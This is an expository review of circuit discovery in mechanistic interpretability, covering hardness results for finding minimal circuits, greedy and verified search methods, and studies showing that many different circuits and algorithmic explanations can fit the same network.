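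Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies which inputs a fixed system could do without while still making the same decision in every case that can arise. If every combination of input values can arise, there is exactly one smallest set of inputs to keep. It consists of the inputs that can each change the decision while all the others are held fixed. To see why, suppose two sets of inputs each determine the decision, and take two cases that agree on the inputs common to both sets. Because every combination can arise, there is a third case that agrees with the first case on one set and with the second case on the other, so all three must lead to the same decision. The inputs common to both sets are therefore enough to determine the decision.

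There is no such guarantee for neurons, since the circuits $\{C\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ in the three-neuron network share no neurons. The argument fails for neurons because removing them changes the function, whereas all candidate sets of inputs describe the same function.

A unique answer can still be hard to find. Simas proves that when a compact set of logic gates defines a system, checking whether the system could do without a particular input is coNP-complete. If some combinations of input values cannot arise, several different sets of inputs may be sufficient, and finding one within a size limit becomes $\Sigma_2^p$-complete.

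He also gives an example of how far a local answer can be from a global one. A classifier of handwritten digits reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 held-out images, but it takes 15 to reproduce them on all $4^{16}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. Simas could establish the figure of 15 without running the classifier billions of times because the classifier is a decision tree, whose branches divide the possible images into a manageable number of regions. An MLP does not generally come with a short list of such regions.

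## Do the hardness results matter for trained networks and for the search methods in use?

Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, but some weaker searches are fast. One finds a quasi-minimal circuit, in which at least one neuron is known to be indispensable. The search methods researchers use are also fast, which raises the questions of which kind of circuit they return and whether the hard cases in the proofs resemble trained networks.

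### What can be found quickly

Adolfi and colleagues find quasi-minimal circuits by binary search. Put the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one after another. At the start the whole network is there and the output is right. At the end nothing is left and the output is wrong. Somewhere in between, removing one more neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, and the neuron in question is its breaking point. The algorithm finds such a place in four steps:

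1. Mark the full network "works" and the empty one "fails".
2. Run the circuit halfway between the two marks on the input.
3. If it gives the network's output, move the "works" mark there. Otherwise move the "fails" mark there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the marks are one removal apart.

On input (1, 1), all three neurons of the network from the first section have activation 1, and the output is 1 if $A + B + 2C \ge 2$. Suppose the order of removal is $A$, $C$, $B$. The algorithm first tests $\{B, C\}$, which works because the sum is 3, and then $\{B\}$, which fails because the sum is 1. The marks are now adjacent, so the algorithm returns $\{B, C\}$ with $C$ as the breaking point. $B$ is unnecessary because $C$ alone is sufficient, but the algorithm never tests $\{C\}$. With the order $A$, $B$, $C$, it would return $\{C\}$.

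Each run halves the distance between the marks, so a network of a million neurons needs about 20 runs. Removing the least important neurons first, as judged by gradients for instance, tends to give smaller circuits. But the guarantee is weak, because any network with one indispensable neuron is already quasi-minimal. If the first neuron in the order is one that every sufficient circuit needs, every test fails and the algorithm correctly returns the whole network.

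The search also requires the empty circuit to fail, as Hadad and colleagues state. On input (1, 0), the three-neuron network outputs 0, and so does every subset of its neurons, including the empty one. No neuron is therefore a breaking point, and no quasi-minimal circuit exists.

Quasi-minimal patching works in a similar way. We look for a set of neurons that, when set to their activations on input $y$, make the network give $y$'s output on other inputs. We also want to identify one neuron in the set whose patch is indispensable. Patching every neuron gives $y$'s output. Patching none gives a different output for at least one of the other inputs, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain. Binary search again finds a point where undoing one more patch changes the output for at least one of these inputs. With $y = (1, 1)$ and the single other input (1, 0), undoing patches in the order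 $A$, $B$, $C$ leaves a patch on $C$, while the order $C$, $A$, $B$ leaves a patch on $B$.

It is even easier to find neurons that respond to a concept. Adolfi and colleagues ask for neurons whose activation is at least some threshold on every input in one set and below it on every input in another. Finding them takes one run of the network per input and a check of each neuron's activations. In the three-neuron network, if the concept is "both inputs are 1" and the threshold is 1, only $C$ qualifies. The search stays fast even if ablating the neuron must also change the behaviour. It is fast because each neuron can be checked separately, whereas in the clique network the value of keeping a neuron depends on which others are kept. In a language model, however, the search may well find no neurons, since a polysemantic neuron also fires on inputs outside the concept.

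Robustness is manageable only for small regions, since the million or so runs that suffice for 20 neurons become about a trillion for 40.

### Does ACDC find quasi-minimal circuits?

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, removing one component at a time. It leaves a component out if the removal changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold on a sample of inputs, and restores it otherwise. Hadad and colleagues note that many other circuit-finding methods have the same greedy structure.

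Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard, such as finding a minimal sufficient circuit. They consider it well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits instead. They think this explains why circuits found in practice often fail on new inputs, contain superfluous parts, and vary widely with the task and settings.

The theorems don't fully support the argument about superfluous parts. Finding a minimal circuit is NP-hard when there is a size limit, but ACDC has no size limit, and the complexity of finding a minimal circuit of any size is still open. So ACDC's running time alone doesn't show that it must miss minimal circuits. A more direct explanation for the superfluous parts is that two components can cancel each other out, as in the XOR example from the previous section, and a method that tries removing components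 only one at a time then keeps both.

Greedy search can also return a circuit that isn't quasi-minimal. For example, a network might have three neurons $a$, $b$ and $c$, all with activation 1, and output 1 if $a + b - c \ge 1$. The whole network outputs 1. A greedy pass that tests the neurons in that order keeps $a$ and $b$, because removing either one lowers the sum to 0 and changes the output. It then removes $c$, which raises the sum to 2 and leaves the output at 1. The pass ends with $\{a, b\}$, but either neuron alone would now be enough, so neither is a breaking point and the circuit isn't quasi-minimal.

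Hadad and colleagues therefore prove only that a single greedy pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. When the pass first puts a component back, the circuit then has a breaking point, but later removals can make that component unnecessary. In the example, a second pass would remove $a$ and end with $\{b\}$. Repeating the passes until one removes nothing guarantees that every remaining component is a breaking point, though the circuit may still contain cancelling pairs.

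Failures on new inputs can come from the search or from checking only a sample of inputs. Keeping the greedy search and replacing the check, as Hadad and colleagues did, can show how much the search contributes.

### Replacing the sample with a proof

Let $f_G(z)$ be the full network's output on input $z$, and $f_C(z)$ the output of a circuit $C$ when the removed components are fixed at zero. A circuit is input-robust around the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ if

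$$|f_C(z) - f_G(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of some } x_j.$$

Here "within $\varepsilon$" means that no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers infinitely many inputs, but only those close to the chosen ones, so it lies between local and global sufficiency.

The second guarantee concerns the values given to the removed components. A circuit is patching-robust if

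$$|f_C(x_j \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f_G(x_j)| \le \delta$$

for every $x_j$ and for every set of activations $\alpha$ that the removed components take on some input in a given region. This answers the complaint that zero is an arbitrary value. The circuit has to work with all the values the other components really take in the region.

To check either property, Hadad and colleagues put a copy of the circuit next to the full network and treat the two as one larger network. They then use the program α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. The program computes upper and lower bounds on the activations over the whole region, layer by layer. If the final bounds are too loose to settle this, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. For patching, the circuit and the full network receive separate inputs, and the full network supplies the activations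 for the components missing from the circuit.

Verifying ReLU networks exactly is itself NP-hard, so this approach moves some of the difficulty from the search to the check. Hadad and colleagues allow 45 seconds of case-splitting per query, and a query that takes longer ends without an answer.

### When greedy search does give a minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues compare four search procedures. All of them work with any test of sufficiency, whether it uses a sample or a proof.

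| Procedure | Tests for $n$ components | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About $\log_2 n$ | A quasi-minimal circuit |
| One greedy pass | $n$ | A sufficient circuit, which is minimal if the test is monotonic |
| Repeated greedy passes | Up to $n(n+1)/2$ | A circuit in which every component is a breaking point |
| Hitting sets | Exponentially many at worst | A minimum circuit, if the test is monotonic |

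For 72 components, that means about 7 tests for the binary search, 72 for one pass and at most 2,628 for repeated passes.

A test is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass ends with a minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the final circuit $C$ had a smaller part $C'$ that also passed, and let $c$ be a component of $C$ outside $C'$. The greedy pass kept $c$ because the circuit at that stage failed without it. But that circuit without $c$ still contained all of $C'$, so by monotonicity it would have passed, which is a contradiction.

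Ordinary zero-ablation isn't monotonic. With the neurons $a$, $b$ and $c$ above, $\{a\}$ works but $\{a, c\}$ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a combined test is monotonic. In this test, the circuit must work for every input in one region paired with every patch from a second region that contains the first. Adding a component to the circuit can then only make the requirement easier to meet, because the circuit no longer has to work with every value that component could take, only with the one it computes.

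The proof also makes the strong assumption that any mixture of activations from different inputs also occurs on some single input in the region. In the three-neuron network, $A$ is 0 on input (0, 0) and $C$ is 1 on input (1, 1), but no input gives both $A = 0$ and $C = 1$, because $C$ is active only when both inputs are. Neurons in trained networks depend on one another in similar ways. One could allow all mixtures by definition, but the circuit would then have to work with combinations of activations that the network never produces.

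A minimal circuit need not be the smallest. To find a smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets. When the test is monotonic, these are the sets of components whose removal makes the full network fail it. Every sufficient circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. Otherwise, removing that set would leave the circuit intact, and by monotonicity the remaining network would still pass.

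On input (1, 1), the smallest blocking sets of the three-neuron network are $\{A, C\}$ and $\{B, C\}$. Zero-ablation is monotonic here because no weight into the output is negative. The smallest set that shares a neuron with each blocking set is $\{C\}$, the minimum circuit. The other minimal circuit, $\{A, B\}$, also shares a neuron with each.

The algorithm lists blocking sets with one component, then two, then three, and uses a solver to find the smallest set that shares at least one component with each of them, called a minimum hitting set. If that set passes the test, it is a minimum circuit. If not, its size is a lower bound, since no sufficient circuit can have fewer components. The bound limits how much larger a greedy circuit can be than the smallest one, even when the smallest one hasn't been found.

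### How the circuits compare

Hadad and colleagues tested image networks from research on verification. The largest has 72 convolutional filters and the smallest has 8, and the researchers treat each filter as a component. For the network that classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), they treat each neuron as a component instead. They count 31 neurons, but the layer sizes they give (13, 11 and 10) add up to 34.

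The experiments covered at least 100 groups of three test images, with one greedy pass per group. For classification, the images in a group belonged to the same class, and the test compared the network's score for that class with the circuit's. One version checked only the three images, while the other required proof of input robustness around them.

| Task and number of components | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, certified | Time, certified |
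|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet), 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled version took less than half a second on average. All the certified circuits were robust because the search accepted only removals that passed the same robustness check. For traffic signs, only about a quarter of the sampled circuits were robust, although the certified circuits had on average less than one filter more.

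So the greedy search can find robust circuits of similar size when its test requires them. This is evidence against blaming the search for these particular failures. But it doesn't refute the complexity argument, because the guarantee covers only small neighbourhoods and each proof takes a lot of computation.

A circuit counts as non-robust if a single input in the neighbourhood pushes the difference above $\delta$, so the circuits outside the 19.2% may still match the network on most nearby images. The results also depend heavily on how agreement is measured. When the circuit only had to keep the right digit's score ahead of the next-highest score by half the original margin, 73% of the sampled circuits for handwritten digits were robust, with 5.2 neurons on average. When all ten scores had to stay close to the network's, 6% were robust, with 25.6 neurons on average.

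The size of the neighbourhood has an equally large effect. For the digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, 46% of sampled circuits were robust, and certified circuits averaged 14.5 neurons. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and certified circuits averaged 28.8 neurons, about 85% of the network. Some of that growth may occur because the verifier can fail to prove a bound that holds. But the growth suggests that requiring agreement on much larger sets of inputs could leave a circuit almost as large as the network.

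The sampled circuits mostly left out neurons rather than including wrong ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a sampled circuit for digits lacked on average 4.1 neurons that the certified circuit had, and included only 0.8 that it didn't.

The results for patching were similar. Depending on the task and on whether the search used zeros or means, 33% to 63% of the sampled circuits were patching-robust. Certifying took 3 to 90 minutes. For photographs, the certified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they simplified the network very little. For digits, they were smaller than the zero-patched circuits, with 17 neurons compared to 20. This is possible because zero may lie outside the range of values in the patching region, so neither requirement implies the other.

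In a separate experiment on 50 individual digit images, Hadad and colleagues used the combined test along with blocking sets of up to three components. Binary search was fastest but found larger circuits than greedy search, and the hitting-set method was slowest. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound, and some greedy circuits matched it. If the test is monotonic for this network, those circuits are as small as possible. This is direct evidence that a simple heuristic can find a smallest circuit in a trained network, but the network has only 34 neurons.

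The certified search would be hard to run on a language model, mainly because each test gets much harder as the network grows. Hadad and colleagues say that major challenges remain for verifying transformers. The number of greedy tests is a smaller problem. The search on digits took about 18 seconds per neuron, and at that rate the 36,864 MLP neurons of the smallest GPT-2 model would take about eight days. The lower bound is even harder to obtain because the number of neuron sets grows so quickly. There are 6,579 sets of one, two or three among 34 neurons, and more than eight trillion among 36,864.

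### Does worst-case hardness apply?

The most common objection to results like these is that people built the hard networks by hand instead of training them. The wiring of the clique network, for example, is determined by which guests at a party know each other. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as a starting point and add that experiments support it, since existing heuristics often return unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. These failures are weaker evidence than that reply suggests, because a heuristic can also fail on an easy problem, either because it is poorly designed or because its test accepts circuits nobody wanted, as the sampled circuits above show.

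Training may also produce networks in which circuits are easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle and give redundancy as an example. If many circuits produce a behaviour, a crude search is more likely to find one, though researchers then have to choose between rival explanations. They think the evidence so far is against such helpful structure. Even if it exists, they add, researchers would have to describe it before they could use it to build algorithms with guarantees. That last point seems right. Redundancy also makes only a sufficient circuit easier to find, not necessarily the smallest one.

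Researchers who study language models often search over attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead of neurons. The smallest GPT-2 has 156 of these components. Adolfi and colleagues prefer neurons, which they think reflect the computation better, and they point out that their results are relevant to neuron-level searches in transformers because transformers contain MLPs. Their theorems do not settle how hard it is to search over heads and blocks. Even 156 components have more than $10^{46}$ subsets, too many to try them all, but a result about how search time grows with model size doesn't rule out a clever search method that works for a model of fixed size.

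Another objection is that the theorems require the circuit to match an output that is either 0 or 1, while researchers usually accept a small difference in a continuous score. Adolfi and colleagues answer that continuous outputs need not change the complexity, and they suggest future work on approximating the output.

A small change to the clique network supports their answer. In the party of four from the previous section, A, B and C all know one another and D knows only C. Suppose the output is a plain sum with no threshold, and we add one neuron that is always active and contributes 16. The four pair neurons contribute 1 each, so the full network outputs 20. If we accept any circuit within 5% of that, the circuit must output at least 19, so it must keep the added neuron and at least three active pair neurons. The smallest such circuit has 9 neurons: three guests, three pairs, the added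 neuron, the input and the output. If the four guests form a ring instead, any three pairs involve all four guests, so the smallest circuit has 10.

The same construction works for larger parties. One adds some couples who know nobody else if necessary, then chooses the weight of the added neuron so that 5% of the full output equals the number of pairs that may be missing. Finding a circuit within a size limit is therefore still NP-hard with a 5% tolerance. A modest tolerance doesn't remove the hard part, which is choosing neurons that work together.

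Adolfi and colleagues suggest using satisfiability solvers for the local versions of circuit search. These problems can always be translated into a formula for the solver, but the formula may be very large. It needs a variable for keeping or dropping each neuron, and it must also represent how every activation depends on those choices. Two layers of 3,000 neurons each have nine million weights between them, all of which the formula must take into account. Hadad and colleagues report that exact methods of this general kind, which turn a ReLU network into logical or numerical constraints, scale only to small and medium-sized models. Their own hitting-set procedure uses such a solver successfully, but for a choice among only 34 neurons, and it needs a separate verification query to confirm each blocking set.

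The objection about training is the hardest of these to answer with existing theorems. Small tolerances and shallow networks don't make the general problem easy, and solvers help only with small networks, but none of this shows that the problem is hard for trained networks.

### What an average-case theorem would have to show

A theorem showing that circuit search is hard in trained networks would need a probability distribution over those networks. The natural choice is to fix an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure, and to randomize the starting weights and the order of the data. The theorem would have to show that every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of the resulting networks, say one in a hundred. It should also count an algorithm as successful if it meets the standards researchers use in practice, which allow some difference in the output and a circuit perhaps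 twice as large as the smallest. The existing theorems on approximation do not rule out fast algorithms that meet these looser standards.

The clique problem shows what such a result might look like and how far off it is. Suppose each pair of guests at a large party knows each other with probability one half, and someone secretly introduces all the members of one group to each other. If the group's size grows like the square root of the number of guests, known polynomial-time algorithms nearly always find it. If it grows much more slowly, no such algorithm is known, and many computer scientists believe none exists. Clique networks built from these parties would be random networks whose small circuits are probably hard to find. But their wiring would still be based on which guests know each other, and nobody has shown that training produces anything similar.

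A theorem in the other direction might be easier to prove. It would show that circuit search is fast whenever a network has some measurable property, and experiments could then determine how many trained networks have that property. Hadad and colleagues' result on monotonic tests already has this form. To check for monotonicity, researchers could take circuits that pass a test, add components at random, and count how often the larger circuit fails. Frequent failures would show that one greedy pass can't be relied on to give a minimal circuit. If failures were rare, that would be encouraging but not proof, since a few components whose effects cancel can be enough to mislead the search.

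## How many circuits and algorithms can explain the same behaviour?

A network of a few neurons is small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation and test them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for small MLPs that compute logical functions, to see whether only one explanation would pass the usual tests. In almost every network, several passed.

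### Two strategies and their tests

An explanation in their sense consists of an algorithm, such as "compute OR, compute AND, then combine them", and a location, meaning the parts of the network that hold the algorithm's intermediate values. Researchers can start from either.

The circuit-first strategy looks for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its neurons compute. The test for a circuit $S$ is its circuit error, the share of test inputs $X$ on which it disagrees with the full network $M$:

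$$\mathrm{error}(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[S(x) = M(x)].$$

An interpretation counts as valid if it gives a consistent mapping. Such a mapping labels each neuron's activations 0 or 1 and assigns the neuron a logic gate. It is consistent if applying a neuron's gate to the labels of the neurons that feed into it always gives the label of the neuron's own activation. In the three-neuron network from the first section, reading neuron $C$ as an AND gate is consistent, because its activation is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1.

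The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm $H$ and looks for neurons that could hold one of its intermediate variables $v$. The test uses pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Both the algorithm and the network run on $b$, but $v$ takes the value it has on $s$, and the chosen neurons $V$ take the activations they have on $s$. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the two outputs agree:

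$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[M_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{v \leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

A circuit can pass the circuit error test but fail the IIA test. In the three-neuron network, $\{C\}$ has a circuit error of zero, which suggests the algorithm "compute AND in $C$, then pass it on". If so, patching $C$ from (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) should change the output to 0. But $A$ and $B$ are still active and add up to 2, so the output stays at 1. The same happens with the sources (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the IIA is 13/16. The results differ because measuring circuit error involves switching off the rest of the network, while measuring IIA leaves it running.

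### Counting explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues mainly study an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which they trained to compute XOR. Their circuits can leave out individual connections as well as neurons. The network has 18 connections, so there are at most $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible sets of connections. They repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons and several target functions.

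| What they counted | Result | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error in the XOR network | 85 | Nothing |
| Consistent interpretations of those circuits | 535.8 per circuit, 45,543 in all | Gates that a group of neurons computes jointly |
| Mappings with an IIA of 1 in the same network | 159, for two candidate algorithms | All other algorithms for XOR |
| Median interpretations per network, for layers of two to five neurons | 38, rising to 910,000 | Joint gates, and circuits that keep more than about 70% of the network |
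| Median mappings per network, for the same widths | 8, rising to 3,700 | Formulas too deep for the search |

All of these counts except the first are lower bounds. Méloux and colleagues counted only what they call minimal mappings, dropping any mapping that a larger one contains. Both candidate algorithms had perfect mappings in the XOR network. In the experiment on width, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing.

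In another sense the counts are too high, because they include circuits that aren't minimal. Adding a useless connection to a zero-error circuit produces another zero-error circuit, which is counted separately. The three-neuron network has five globally sufficient circuits, but only two are minimal.

### How different are the rivals?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A second XOR network of the same size has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and many of the differences between them are slight.

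The circuit has two neurons in its first hidden layer. In half of the interpretations, the first neuron computes NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and the second computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), and in the other half they are swapped. Both readings work because each neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. If the cutoff for counting a neuron's activity as 1 is below the middle level, the neuron acts as a NAND gate, and if it is above that level, the neuron acts as a NOR gate. If the labels could take three values instead of two, both neurons could be interpreted as encoding how many inputs are 1, and this conflict would disappear.

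Two of the interpretations differ only at the output neuron. If $P$ and $Q$ are the labels of the two neurons below it, the output neuron is "not $P$" in one interpretation and "$Q$ and not $P$" in the other. These gates give different outputs only when $P$ and $Q$ are both 0, which never happens in this circuit.

The algorithm-first search tested 56 formulas for XOR on the same network and found perfect mappings for four. One is "OR and NAND", and another is "neither AND nor NOR", which is the same formula with the labels 0 and 1 swapped on the same neurons. The other two check one condition twice. The mappings differ more seriously in location, since either of two neurons can hold the OR.

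The large totals therefore mix relabellings and idle parts with real differences over which part of the network computes what, so they are a poor measure of how many distinct mechanisms a network might have. But one real difference is enough to show that more than one explanation can pass the tests, and the circuits $\{C\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ in the three-neuron network differ in this way.

### More tasks and a larger network

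Real models are much wider than these networks, which should allow more explanations, but they also learn many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues tested the effect of learning more tasks by training networks with three neurons per hidden layer on one to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, probably because networks that learn more tasks have fewer spare neurons, and then showed no clear change. It is unclear whether width or the number of tasks has the stronger effect in a language model.

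Adding noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

They also trained a larger MLP to tell handwritten zeros from ones (images from the MNIST dataset). Its hidden layers have 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 neurons. Listing all its circuits is infeasible, so they cut the network at the first three-neuron layer and searched only the last part, using the activations that real images produce there. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduce its output. Joining any of these to the whole first part gives a sufficient circuit of the full network on these images, so the full network has at least 3,209 sufficient circuits. But all of them share the first part, where most of the image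 processing happens. The result therefore shows that the narrow end of a larger network has many circuits, but provides little evidence about the rest.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, but it is possible to search for a second one that differs from the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* for indirect object identification in GPT-2, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the name Juana. Each circuit is a subset of about 32,500 connections among attention heads and MLP blocks, and must do the task with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues call these circuits sheaves and found them by gradient descent, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier circuits.

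Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though it is roughly twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share. They found similar pairs for eight other benchmark tasks, with accuracies above 91% and overlaps of 5% to 11% of the connections in either circuit.

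They then collected 20 circuits for the naming task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. These circuits differ in nearly all their connections but share a small part that does most of the task. Of the 7,382 connections that appear in at least one circuit, only 11 appear in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random sets of the same size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and the 11 shared connections achieve over 90% accuracy by themselves. Three of them, which lead from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output, achieve 86.7%. When the researchers excluded these three from the search, they found no circuit for the full task with more than 80% accuracy.

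Chen and colleagues reply that the core is indispensable only if one treats the task as a single behaviour. The test sentences follow two patterns that differ in the order of the names. For each pattern separately, the search found sparse, accurate circuits without any of the three connections. Whether a circuit has essential parts can therefore depend on how broadly one defines the behaviour.

In the full model, removing any one of the three connections lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. The three-neuron network behaves similarly on input (1, 1).

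The two low-overlap circuits also seem unlikely to work as independent alternatives inside the model. Removing the first circuit's connections leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or it stops working when the rest of the network is active. A circuit that works with 96% of the network's connections set to zero may therefore not be the one the full model relies on.

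Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem, which assumes that each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the output scores and that two sets of connections with little overlap add up to nearly the same total. If the model also prefers the right answer by a wide enough margin, both sets give the same answers as the full model. The theorem doesn't prove that two such sets exist. Their existence is plausible because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of connections, so many totals must nearly coincide, but sets with matching totals may still overlap heavily or fail at the task.

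### How circuits vary with data and settings

Established search methods return different circuits after changes that should make no difference. ACDC, which tries removing components one at a time, visits the attention heads of a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled this order and kept everything else the same. When they replaced the activations of removed connections with those from another input, the circuits averaged 353 connections. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one run, only 174 appeared in every run. With zero-ablation, which sets the activations to zero instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 connections, and 302 out of 6,951 appeared in every run.

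Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the importance of each connection from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It has no random steps, but its circuits for the naming task changed when Chen and colleagues changed the names in the prompts. The circuits for different sets of names overlapped less when more connections were kept. A circuit based on one set of names may therefore include connections that have more to do with those names than with the task.

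A third method, Edge Pruning, starts from a random seed. When its circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%, but by only 6.4% when the circuits just had to choose the right name. As with training on several tasks, a stricter requirement leaves fewer ways to meet it. But the naming-task circuits that met the stricter requirement were larger (499 connections on average, compared with 320) and may include parts that matter for the model's general output but not for the task.

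### Every subset of twelve neurons

Interpretability researchers often intervene on a group of neurons and show that the model's answer changes. The company Goodfire, for example, removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a small single-author preprint, Yavuz (2026) asks how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used smaller models and new groups of 12 neurons, since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

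The main experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?". The model has to identify Simba first, then Scar. Yavuz patched 12 neurons at the last position of the prompt, replacing their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). A patch flips the answer if the model's score for "Simba" then exceeds its score for "Scar". Patching all 12 neurons flipped the answer to 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B, while patching 12 random neurons flipped none.

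The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that flipped the answer had one to eight neurons, depending on the question. Among the questions that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. The neurons outside each group, which Yavuz did not test in this way, may include more alternatives.

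These subsets are not sufficient circuits, because the rest of the model keeps running, and they aren't rival algorithms either. Yavuz found that the effects of the neurons roughly add up, and that disjoint subsets were most common when the model preferred the right answer by a small margin. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 (in the units of the model's raw scores) and for 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Similarly, in a close election, many separate groups of voters could each have changed the result, even if there was only one way of counting the votes. The comparison of margins is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the results.

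An earlier experiment in the same preprint shows how a group can look important without carrying any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options in ten questions about capital cities. Yavuz picked 12 neurons by their effect under zero-ablation, and the group then passed the usual checks:

- Zeroing it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.
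- The effects of its neurons added up almost perfectly.
- It had nearly the same effect on rephrased questions, and reduced the preference by 24% on ten new ones.

But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed nothing. The activations were almost constant, with a median size of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12 between questions. Zeroing them removed a constant that later layers depend on rather than a fact about Paris, much as deleting a bias would. Substituting activations from other questions can reveal this problem because it keeps whatever the questions have in common, while a comparison with random neurons shows only that the chosen group matters more than most.

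Even in the *Lion King* experiment, part of the effect was not specific. Patching the neurons with activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba reduced the model's preference for the right answer by a median of 85% to 92%.

### Redundancy makes circuits easier to find and harder to single out

Adolfi and colleagues see a trade-off in redundancy, which helps a crude search but leaves rival explanations to choose between. A small change to the three-neuron network shows this. In the original network, the output is 1 when $A + B + 2C \ge 2$, and five of the eight subsets of neurons are sufficient, so a random guess has a 5/8 chance of success. If we raise the threshold from 2 to 4, the network still computes AND, but only the full set of three neurons is sufficient. The answer is now unique, and a random guess has a 1/8 chance of finding it. Single ablations on input (1, 1) also become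 informative, since removing any one neuron changes the output.

Finding a working circuit is easier when a larger proportion of candidates work, but having more working circuits makes it harder to choose among them. A larger network can make both tasks harder. In the networks of Méloux and colleagues, the number of possible sets of connections grows about a billionfold when layers go from two neurons to five. The median number of interpretations they counted grew about 24,000-fold, although that count leaves out the denser circuits.

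In principle, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could select one explanation out of 910,000. Circuit error, consistency and IIA can't narrow the list, because every explanation on it has already passed the test for its strategy. Preferring small circuits would remove many of them, but it would again require the NP-hard search for the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this preference would be enough, since several explanations can be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Even counting the remaining circuits is #P-hard in general.

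### Can any algorithm be aligned with any network?

The algorithm-first strategy has a further source of non-uniqueness. Researchers seldom expect an intermediate variable to have its own small set of neurons, so they first transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, and then patch some of the new coordinates. The standard method, distributed alignment search, learns this map, usually a rotation, by gradient descent.

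Recoding can make very different algorithms fit the same network. For the three-neuron network, consider the invertible linear map

$$V = A + B - 2C, \qquad W = A + B - C, \qquad U = A - B.$$

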